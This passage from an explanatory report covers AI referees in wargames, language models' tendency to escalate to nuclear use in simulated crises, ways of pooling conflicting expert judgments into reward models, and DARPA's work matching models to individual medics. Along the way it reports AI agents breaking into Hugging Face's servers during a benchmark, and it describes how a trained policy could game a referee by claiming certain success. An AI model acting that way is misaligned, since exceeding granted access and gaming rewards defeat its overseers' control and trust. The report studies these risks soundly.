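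Rigid adjudication is also fast. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that it lets people play many hobby wargames without a referee. Speed matters for training because a policy may need many practice games. The policy for the simulated town practised on more than 8,000 epidemics. At 42 moves per game, as in Epstein's exercise, 8,000 games would need 336,000 rulings. Human referees could not make that many, so in practice the referee would have to be a rulebook or an AI.

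### Changing the referee but not the dice

Epstein measured how much the choice of method matters by replaying nine games that had an AI referee. The games are about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, take 42 actions per game, or 378 across all nine. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the referee, so any difference in outcome came from the new referee's rulings.

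Two language models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refereed the actions under both semi-rigid and free rules, and then did so again. This is the share of outcomes that changed when the same model ruled a second time:

| | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A referee who starts from a rulebook should vary less than one who doesn't, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Copying the rulebook does not fully explain the stability. Under semi-rigid rules, Opus was more consistent than Gemini, although Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 93%.

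Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid rules and 17.5% under free ones. Each model's own inconsistency accounts for most of those changes. The swap itself added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

A panel of four models from different developers reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Total successes rose only from 271 to 279, so comparing overall success rates would show little difference. The reversals would affect a policy in training more, because it learns from the result of each move, and a reversed ruling teaches it the opposite lesson about that move.

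Epstein had expected the rulings that divided the panel most to be the most likely to change, but the correlation was 0.02. Panel members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Designers therefore could not have used either signal to choose rulings for human review.

Some of the exercise's published conclusions depended on very few rulings. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work was based on 15 rulings across the nine games. The agents did so in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. With Gemini as a semi-rigid referee, they did so in eight games on the first run and six on the second. By contrast, a conclusion based on 190 rulings held in all nine games on every referee's first run and in eight games on one repeat. Escalation to nuclear war in a game may also depend on one or two rulings, so the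 outcome that matters most could be among the least stable.

The experiment measures whether rulings are stable, not whether they are correct. The exercise has no right answers, and no human referee ruled on the same actions, though Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of them. That check is needed because an AI judge agreed only moderately with human planners in MA-Bench. The experiment had no human participants, and its players followed a script, so nobody reacted to a changed ruling. In a live game, one early reversal could alter every later move. Epstein also founded the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit if more people adopted these methods, although the paper reports the predictions that failed.

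Other evidence on AI referees is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, staff at a NATO training centre in Norway let an AI run a whole wargame by itself. It produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In a later test with human players, it followed the rules much better once staff supplied them in a structured format. The announcement gives no figures. Cohen's *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) doubts that language models will ever run a game based on argued moves as a professional does, but offers no test results.

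### The referee as the dominant player

Human referees' power over the game is a more serious problem than their inconsistency. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011) argues that the referee is the most powerful player in a game about a new kind of conflict. The paper contrasts such games with ordinary battles, where physics and a long record of small-unit combat limit what can happen, so the referee only has to choose among known possibilities, often with dice.

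No such record exists for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because none has taken place. The referee must decide what could happen, what did happen, and then what to tell each side, yet knows no more about such a war than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the referee's advisers aren't playing if they are better informed. Referees thus make up the rules as the game goes on, "from a position of ignorance". They also tend to be senior people, whose past success can make them overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

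Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study referees' decisions in the same way as players' decisions. In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College, analysts did part of this by comparing the messages each side meant to send with the messages the other side received, but they didn't examine the referees.

Under the proposal, analysts would also pay less attention to what players decide and more to what they believe, because people cannot reliably predict how they would act in a real crisis. This objection applies less to a trained policy, which would respond the same way to the same information whether or not the crisis was real. The objection to referees applies more strongly to a trained policy, because a human player may doubt a strange ruling, but a training algorithm treats every ruling as a fact about the world.

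Downes-Martin supports the argument with general research on overconfidence, not with measurements of wargame referees. But the argument's central step needs little evidence, because a referee's account of a conflict is an opinion if nobody has seen how that kind of conflict develops.

### Learning the referee's habits

A policy trained against one referee can learn what that referee accepts instead of what would work. Under Epstein's rigid rule, for example, the player's claim sets the target, so a policy could learn to claim a 100% chance of success for every move. The target would fall to 1, and even a hopeless plan would succeed 95% of the time, because only a roll of 1 would fail.

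Referees with more freedom can ignore such claims. Epstein measured the correlation between the player's claimed odds and the target, where −1 means that the claim fully determined the target and 0 means no relation. The correlation was −0.93 for Gemini under semi-rigid rules, −0.31 for Gemini under free rules, and close to zero for the panel. Semi-rigid rules may therefore make a referee more consistent but also easier to manipulate. But the scripted players were not trying to exaggerate, so these figures do not show how a free referee would respond to a policy that had learned to argue persuasively.

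If a referee rules inconsistently at random, the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of games, though training takes longer. A consistent bias does not cancel out, however many games are played. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) makes a similar point about running one language model many times, which makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias. A low re-run rate in Epstein's table therefore does not mean that a referee is safe to train against.

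Designers can rotate referees during training, as a British defence handbook cited by Epstein recommends for human games, and then test the policy with a referee not used in training. A sharp drop in its score would suggest that it had learned the habits of the earlier referees. Designers can also limit how much of the score the referee controls. Epstein suggests scoring whatever can be checked mechanically, such as whether a player kept its commitments, and leaving the rest to judgment. If the referee controls 15% of the score, changing referees can move the score by at most 15%. As with training on several simulators, neither step would reveal an error that all the referees share.

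### Language models as players in nuclear crises

Researchers have studied language models more often as players than as referees. In one of two influential studies from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models of the time run imaginary countries, and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how another language model generated the consequences of their actions. The escalation could therefore have come partly from the referee. In the other study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

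Newer models escalate too, at least in some games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The list included eight kinds of concession, and no model chose any of them.

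GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, since the two always came together. Still, a policy rewarded for winning this game would probably learn to escalate.

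The game's rules also produced some of the worst outcomes. To imitate accidents and miscommunication, the program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. A reward based only on how the game ended would punish GPT-5.2 for a step it had not chosen.

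*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has no opponent or referee. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models each chose from a fixed set of options. In the escalation scenarios, two of the five options were nuclear, so a random choice would be nuclear 40% of the time. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, and almost all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of responses.

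This figure conflicts with Payne's 95% less than it seems to, because Payne counted whole games. An average game involved about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be

1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 45%

The rest of the gap could come from the models, the scenarios, the pressure of an opponent or the rules for winning.

The models were also inconsistent. Each answered every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect prejudice or sound strategy, and we cannot determine which from the benchmark, because it has no right answers.

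Small changes in wording also affect what models choose. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland's sovereignty, the escalation rate across eight models rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

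### Why the models escalate

League and Dawson, of the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation in their own game but did not find it at first. Two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute entered a crisis, and the AI players avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players had set their own aims until then. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

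Researchers have offered three explanations for the escalation they observe. Payne attributes it mainly to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an April 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, attribute it to the text the models learned from, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the game causes it, especially through the goals it sets. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's by letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

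The other 2026 results suggest that no single explanation is enough. Jensen and colleagues' models sometimes threatened nuclear force with no opponent to beat, so escalation does not require a competitive game. Nor is it a fixed trait of a model, because the same models responded differently when the country changed, and some also did when the researchers added sentences about a threat to that country's survival.

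League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these causes. It would keep the model version and scenario fixed, and vary only whether players write their own moves and whether the game assigns them a goal. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. The result would matter for any policy trained in such games, because reinforcement learning always gives the policy something to maximise. If an assigned goal causes escalation, the training itself could make a restrained model more aggressive.

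## What happens when the experts disagree

Experts often grade the same decision differently. In MA-Bench, for instance, the kappa for agreement among the planners was only 0.42. Someone therefore has to choose how to combine the grades into one reward. The best choice depends on why the experts disagree, which can't be determined from the grades alone.

### Four reasons for the same split

Suppose ten experts grade two plans for evacuating a coastal town before a storm. Plan P sends everyone over a single bridge, and plan Q uses two slower inland roads. Six experts rate P 7 out of 10 and Q 6. The other four rate P 0 and Q 6. The zeros could have any of these causes:

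| Cause | What the four experts had in mind | What designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | They misread the map and thought the bridge was closed | Ask them to grade the plan again |
| Different information | They know that a recent inspection found cracks in the bridge | Show everyone the inspection report, then repeat the grading |
| Different theory | They expect frightened drivers to block the bridge | Treat the outcome as uncertain and simulate both possibilities |
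| Different values | The plan moves nursing-home residents last, which they find unacceptable | Have someone with the authority to do so choose between the values openly |

Averaging the grades works well for slips, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. It works badly when the experts have different information, since six people who haven't read the inspection report outweigh four who have. When the experts hold different theories, P's average of 4.2 is meaningful, because it is the rating P deserves if the four have a 40% chance of being right about the drivers. When they hold different values, the same 4.2 is a political compromise that nobody chose, and collecting more grades will not settle the dispute.

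Follow-up questions can separate some of these causes. Designers can measure slips by having experts rate a few of the same plans again weeks later, without telling them which ones are repeats. They can also ask how good plan P would be if the bridge stayed clear. Experts who feared a traffic jam would raise their rating, while those who object to moving nursing-home residents last would not.

Without such questions, a reward model cannot distinguish the causes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's data, including random errors, private information and differing values.

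### Disagreement among psychiatrists and chatbot raters

Two studies from 2026 measured expert disagreement in detail. Neither concerns wars, pandemics or disasters, and neither trained a system on the experts' labels.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental-health problems. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

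The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the AI explained its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this factor, while another gave an average of 3.8. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

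Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that a better rubric could not remove. A rubric could still make the conflict easier to see. If it had one yes-or-no item for the explicit reminder and another for the suggestion of professional help, the psychiatrists would probably agree on most marks. They would still disagree about how much each item should count, but designers could inspect the two weights in dispute.

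The psychiatrists also disagreed slightly more on dangerous topics. Ratings of responses about suicide differed from the psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit disorder. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The psychiatrists disagreed as much about responses on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have given a different score the second time. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats a 5 for harm as the most harmful, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist, who gave the highest harm scores, found the responses dangerous or safe. Because the study had only three raters, it shows that trained experts can disagree this much, but not how common such disagreement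 is.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. In 9.2% of those, the two groups chose opposite winners.

Despite these differences, the six chatbots ranked the same whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. That is partly luck, because Jha estimates an 86% probability that a ranking of ten chatbots would change. A reward model learns from individual labels, so such differences can affect it more than they affect a ranking, but Jha did not train one to test this.

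Jha also tested three AI judges, which all agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. An AI judge that replaces scarce crisis experts could therefore shift the reward towards lay opinion.

Some apparent disagreement comes from forcing people to choose. Two experts who find both evacuation plans acceptable may pick different ones. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians who were not experts to accept or reject each of three AI answers to questions about local life. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, and for 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers.

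Chua and colleagues interpret this as a consensus that choosing a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and at that rate, random acceptance would have given about 80% of questions two or more accepted answers. The study therefore shows that people will accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Crisis designers could still borrow the format by asking whether each plan is acceptable as well as which is better.

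### The same ratings under five pooling rules

The ten experts' ratings of the evacuation plans lead to different choices under common ways of combining them:

| Pooling rule | Plan P | Plan Q | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 votes | 4 votes | P |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.41 higher than Q | 0.41 lower than P | P |
| Median rating | 7 | 6 | P |
| Mean rating | 4.2 | 6 | Q |
| Lowest rating, to protect the least satisfied expert | 0 | 6 | Q |

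The Bradley–Terry figure is the difference in reward at which the model predicts a 60% preference for P, ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. A policy trained on this reward would learn to send the town's residents over the bridge.

The pairwise labels record which plan each expert prefers but not by how much. Six experts prefer P by one point and four prefer Q by six, but each preference counts as one vote. If the four had rated P 5.9 instead of 0, they would still have preferred Q, so the labels and the fitted reward would have been the same.

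Mean ratings keep this information, but they assume that every expert uses the scale the same way. Here that assumption can be fairly wrong without changing the result, because Q wins unless the four would really give P more than 4.5. Experts can also exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers Q can give P a 0 to lower its average, and under the lowest-rating rule a single such expert can veto a plan. Pairwise labels don't remove the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences in comparisons.

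Comparisons contain more information about the strength of preferences when experts are inconsistent. Suppose the experts judge the plans many times. The six who slightly prefer P choose it 73% of the time, while the four who strongly prefer Q almost always choose Q. P then wins only about 44% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit favours Q. If each expert always chose the plan they preferred, the comparisons would not show how strong those preferences were.

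Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this loss of information can matter. They measure each person's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β for how reliably they pick the option they like more. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there are cases in which

best possible average satisfaction ÷ average satisfaction achieved ≥ (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

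or comes as close to this limit as one likes. At β = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the better one 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. The trained system could then provide only 40% of the satisfaction that was possible.

Standard reward modelling has a weaker guarantee. Its worst-case ratio grows at least about as fast as β, and can grow exponentially if training also keeps the policy close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, achieves the best possible guarantee. But it would still choose P in the evacuation example, because P wins the only vote.

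The designers' choice of plans to compare can also change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if experts compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks plans by their average chance of beating the others, which is a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose the designers add plan R, a slightly worse version of Q that all ten experts rate 5. P beats Q 60% of the time and R 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Q beats P 40% of the time and R every time, so its average is 70%. Q now has the higher reward, although no expert has changed their mind about P or Q. Ranking by mean rating would have put Q first with or without R.

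### How weighting by agreement can silence a correct minority

Another response is to give more weight to reliable experts. Cooke's performance weights do this by scoring experts on questions with known answers. Where no such questions exist, designers often estimate reliability from how often an expert agrees with colleagues.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further by learning a trust weight for each expert along with the reward. If α is the expert's trust weight and R is the reward, then

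P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−α × (R_A − R_B))]

If α is positive, the expert's choices count as they are, and if it is near zero, they hardly count. A negative α means the expert usually prefers the worse option, so the method learns from the reverse of their choices.

The researchers tested this with simulated experts and robots. On one task, three of four experts were reliable and the fourth systematically preferred worse behaviour. The policy trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time, while one trained with a standard method that weighted all four experts equally almost never succeeded.

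The method depends on most of the experts being right. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the correct version cannot be determined from the experts' choices alone. Training therefore starts with equal trust in every expert, which lets the majority set the direction. In tests of the reward learning alone, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones.

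In the evacuation example, the four experts who reject the bridge are in the minority. If they opposed the majority in most comparisons, their trust weights would become negative, and the method would count their objections to the bridge as votes for it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's choices could override legitimate minority views.

Milder methods can also remove a correct minority. Suppose ten experts make 100 comparisons. They all agree on 60, but the same four dissent on the other 40, which depend on whether drivers will block the bridge. Each member of the majority agrees with the other nine experts 82% of the time on average, and each dissenter 73% of the time. A rule that excludes anyone below 75% would remove the four dissenters. The remaining six would agree on everything, and if the dissenters were right about the drivers, all six would be wrong on those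 40 comparisons.

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) excluded one expert whose agreement with the others fell below a 75% cutoff. A low agreement score can mean that an expert is careless or that they know something their colleagues don't, so it is a good reason to ask the expert for an explanation but not to discard their grades.

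### Rewards that keep the disagreement

Instead of settling on one value, a reward model can predict how widely experts' opinions of a plan will vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two rewards closer together. Their model predicts an average reward r and a spread s for each option:

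P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Comparisons alone cannot determine the spreads, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues prove that the spreads can be determined by adding two labels for each option, which record whether it passes a low quality threshold and whether it passes a high one. Their method outperformed the alternatives on four collections of split judgments, including MultiPref, though AI models supplied the threshold labels.

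In the evacuation example, a model trained on comparisons alone must give P the higher average, because 60% of the experts prefer it. If the experts also say whether each plan deserves at least 3 and at least 6.5, their answers reveal a split over P, with 60% saying yes to both and 40% saying no to both. The method can't represent this split, because no normal distribution has that shape and the method's formula for the spread would divide by zero. A model that predicts the share of experts who would place a plan in each quality band could describe both camps.

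Once a model predicts the spread, the policy can avoid plans on which opinions vary widely. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean rating lowers P from 4.2 to 0.8 and leaves Q at 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar penalty on chatbot answers. They trained a reward model on data in which some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. Marking down answers with widely varying predicted scores made the model much less likely to prefer responses to harmful requests.

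Designers can also keep several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set in which the share of models that prefer an option matches the share of people who do. For the evacuation, models with 60% of the total weight would prefer P, and the rest would prefer Q. The number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of people, and the designers don't have to know who gave which label. However, the set still records only which plan people prefer, not how strongly the four experts object.

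Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme reward models without changing the overall shares much. Their definition of extreme would protect a large minority better than a lone dissenter. If the experts split six to four on everything, a model that always sided with the four would disagree with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the best possible model, and that difference is too small to count as extreme. A model that always sided with one dissenter out of ten would disagree 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the best, and could be removed.

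Each reward model produces its own policy, so someone has to decide how to use them. A chatbot can show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead gives different groups of users different mixes of options. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have been 8% more satisfied with the best single mix for that group than with what it received, compared with 28% when everyone received the same mix.

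A government can't run a separate evacuation for each group, and picking a policy at random would send the town over the bridge 60% of the time. It makes more sense to show the officials in charge both plans, how many experts backed each one, and why.

Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend that mental-health chatbots act more cautiously, or pass the case to a person, where experts disagree most. In a crisis, this creates two problems. If experts split as often as they did in MultiPref, the system would hand back half of its decisions. Waiting for a human decision can also be the most dangerous choice, because the storm keeps moving while officials deliberate. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the system does in the meantime.

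### Ten experts who departed from a formula together

Okabe and colleagues studied a case in which experts disagreed less with one another than with a formula. The experts were judging "flat bands", ranges of electron states in a crystal whose energy hardly varies, which can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Ten researchers in materials science or condensed-matter physics looked at the same 200 pairs of diagrams and chose the material with the flatter band. The formula scores a material by how little the energy varies in its flattest band near a reference level. In the pairs where both the experts' majority vote and the score clearly favoured one material, they favoured the same one 83% of the time.

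The researchers then asked whether the remaining differences were random mistakes. Suppose two experts follow the score but make independent errors, departing from it in shares e₁ and e₂ of the comparisons. They should then disagree with each other in a share of

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Suppose two experts each depart from the score in 20% of comparisons. They should disagree in 32% of comparisons if their errors are independent, but never if they follow a shared rule. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than independent errors would predict.

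This alone does not prove that the experts share a criterion, because they might make their mistakes on the same diagrams, the ones that are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Okabe and colleagues grouped the comparisons by how clearly the score separated the two materials and recalculated the predicted disagreement within each group. Experts still disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted. The researchers also simulated experts who found some comparisons difficult but shared no criterion. Across 400 simulations, the gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5. The count of 44 pairs is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because 4% to 9% of the simulations matched it.

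Slips also seem to explain only part of the difference in a separate set of 3,504 expert choices. The researchers estimated that about 5% of those choices were reversed by mistake, but 21% departed from the score. They trained a reward model on expert choices and used it to steer an AI system that generates crystals. A blinded rater, one of the researchers, preferred the steered system's crystals in 65% of comparisons.

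The test provides good evidence that the experts share a criterion, but it cannot show whether that criterion is an insight or a bias. It uses only how often experts depart from the score and from one another, and those figures would be the same whether all ten had noticed something important that the formula omits or had learned the same bad habit.

Some of the agreement may also come from the instructions. The instructions for the training comparisons described a flatter band as one with a wide flat region, ideally isolated from other bands, but the score ignores isolation. The ten experts in the test also received guidance. An AI model given the same images, question and guidance agreed with the majority of experts in 25 of the 27 comparisons where that majority disagreed with the score. If an AI model can pick up the experts' criterion from the images and instructions, that criterion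 may owe little to years of experience.

Evidence from outside the panel suggests that at least part of the criterion is useful. The reward model ranks the known compound KCo₂As₂ highly, although filtering by the score would discard it. Other researchers had already linked that compound's unusual magnetic behaviour to a flat band. The next step is to make the new crystals that the system proposed and measure them in a laboratory.

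Suppose ten strategists all reject a plan that a war simulator ranks highly. No laboratory experiment can settle whether they are right. The designers would have to ask the strategists what they think the simulator gets wrong, then check each answer against the simulator's assumptions. They could read the code to confirm that a feature is missing, such as fire from buildings, but they would have no comparable way to check a theory of escalation.

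## Matching a system to one expert's way of deciding

Designers can choose one trusted person and make the system decide as that person would, instead of pooling grades from experts who disagree. The most developed attempt is In the Moment, a research programme that DARPA announced in 2022. It began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and too few supplies decides whom to treat first.

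The idea behind DARPA's *In the Moment* programme came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare the outline drawn by software with the range of outlines drawn by experts. If it falls within that range, they count the software as comparable to a human. The programme now concentrates on individuals. According to DARPA, its main question is whether matching an AI to a particular person makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the AI.

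### Measuring a medic and steering a model

Researchers first choose *attributes*, tendencies that lead competent people to decide differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew six from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. The latest trials, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, presented in 2026, use four:

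| Attribute | What someone with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Favours patients who were not to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Favours patients from their own military unit |
| Personal safety | Protects themselves first when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

The next step is to measure the attributes with short dilemmas. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one attribute, "volume of life", that separates medics who would treat several moderately injured patients from those who would treat the one most badly hurt. Because the same medic may choose differently from case to case, the researchers record a profile of how often each medic makes each kind of choice.

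The team estimates that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per scenario, but its trials used about 12 per attribute and later only six per scenario. A medic who would favour the larger group 70% of the time has about a one in four chance of favouring it in three or fewer of six dilemmas. To learn more from so few answers, the team later compared each person's answers with those of a larger reference group.

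The researchers then steer a language model towards the profile. The simplest way is to prompt the model with a description of an attribute and instructions to decide like someone who scores high or low on it. Hu and colleagues tested this on 62 dilemmas whose answers they had labelled in advance. When the target was a low score, their best model chose the matching answer 51% of the time without these instructions and 76% with them. The researchers then sampled the model ten times, five of them with instructions for the opposite target, and counted each of those five answers as a vote against the option it chose. This raised accuracy to 86%.

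*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for comparing such methods side by side. In one of its dilemmas, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief is more seriously injured. A model without a target treats the thief first, but the same model treats the other person first when told to value moral merit. Across the triage dilemmas, prompting raised accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, depending on the model.

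Another method uses worked examples, and the language model no longer makes the choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, show the model five similar dilemmas with scored answers, and it then scores each new option from 0 to 1 on every attribute. A fixed formula selects the option closest to the target:

distance = √[Σ (option's score − target score)²]

Suppose one medic scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.3 for affiliation focus, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. The system has to choose between two invented patients:

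| Patient | Merit | Affiliation | Distance from first medic | Distance from second medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier from the medic's unit who caused the crash | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Civilian who was hit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The system treats the civilian first when matched to the first medic and the soldier first when matched to the second. Anyone can inspect the scores behind the choice. But the formula doesn't account for how badly each patient is hurt unless the designers add that as an attribute. Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers. Kitware, the company that developed the method, describes its use in the triage work in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

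Finally, the researchers score the match. Cohn and colleagues compare the medic's profile with the system's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is the share of the medic's decisions that are of a given kind, q is the same share for the system, and m is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. If the medic favours the blameless patient in 80% of cases, the divergence is 0.07 when the system does so in 50% of cases and 0.28 when it does so in 20%.

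### Using the match as a reward

Prompting and worked examples are not reinforcement learning. The language model doesn't change, no simulator shows what happens to the patients, and no algorithm searches for the choices that bring the most reward over time. An operator can match a different medic by changing the target, without retraining anything. DARPA (2023) expected triage to need methods that don't rely mainly on training data, because those that do can be "notoriously brittle".

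The match score could still become part of a reward:

reward = score for the outcome + λ × match with the expert's profile

A larger λ gives more weight to matching the expert's way of deciding, relative to the outcome. Training on the match alone would resemble imitation learning, but it would need only the expert's profile, not a record of what the expert did in each situation. The profile could therefore be used to grade decisions in a crisis the expert has never faced, provided the expert's priorities would stay the same there.

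Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a simple version of this reward as the programme expanded into cyber defence. They trained a policy to defend a simulated computer network, using a reward that ignored some critical servers. They then tried to make it protect those servers in two ways. One added a bonus during training for each action that served a chosen priority, such as keeping services available. The other left the trained policy unchanged and mixed in a second policy, which favours actions close to a target:

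chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under trained policy + α × chance under matching policy

These are the results when the priority was availability. The match score is the share of steps on which the policy chose an action that served the priority, and lower damage is better:

| Method | Match, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Match, 46 machines | Damage, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
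| No matching | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Bonus in training (λ = 3) | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Matching policy alone (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

On the small network, the policy trained with the bonus prevented more damage than the matching policy, even though it matched the priority less often. The matching policy also neglected the rest of the network so badly that it scored −5,492 on the original reward, worse than the −3,199 scored by a defender that only watched.

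On the larger network, the bonus almost stopped working. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that its signal became too rare or too weak as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 508. The equal mixture kept a stable match score, which is unsurprising because the mixture takes about half of its actions from the matching policy by design.

The researchers set the experiment's targets themselves, so it did not match a system to any human expert. It shows that a match can work as a training reward in a small simulation and fail in a larger one. It does not show whether a real expert's profile would make a good reward. The programme has also supported the study *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

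### What the medics preferred

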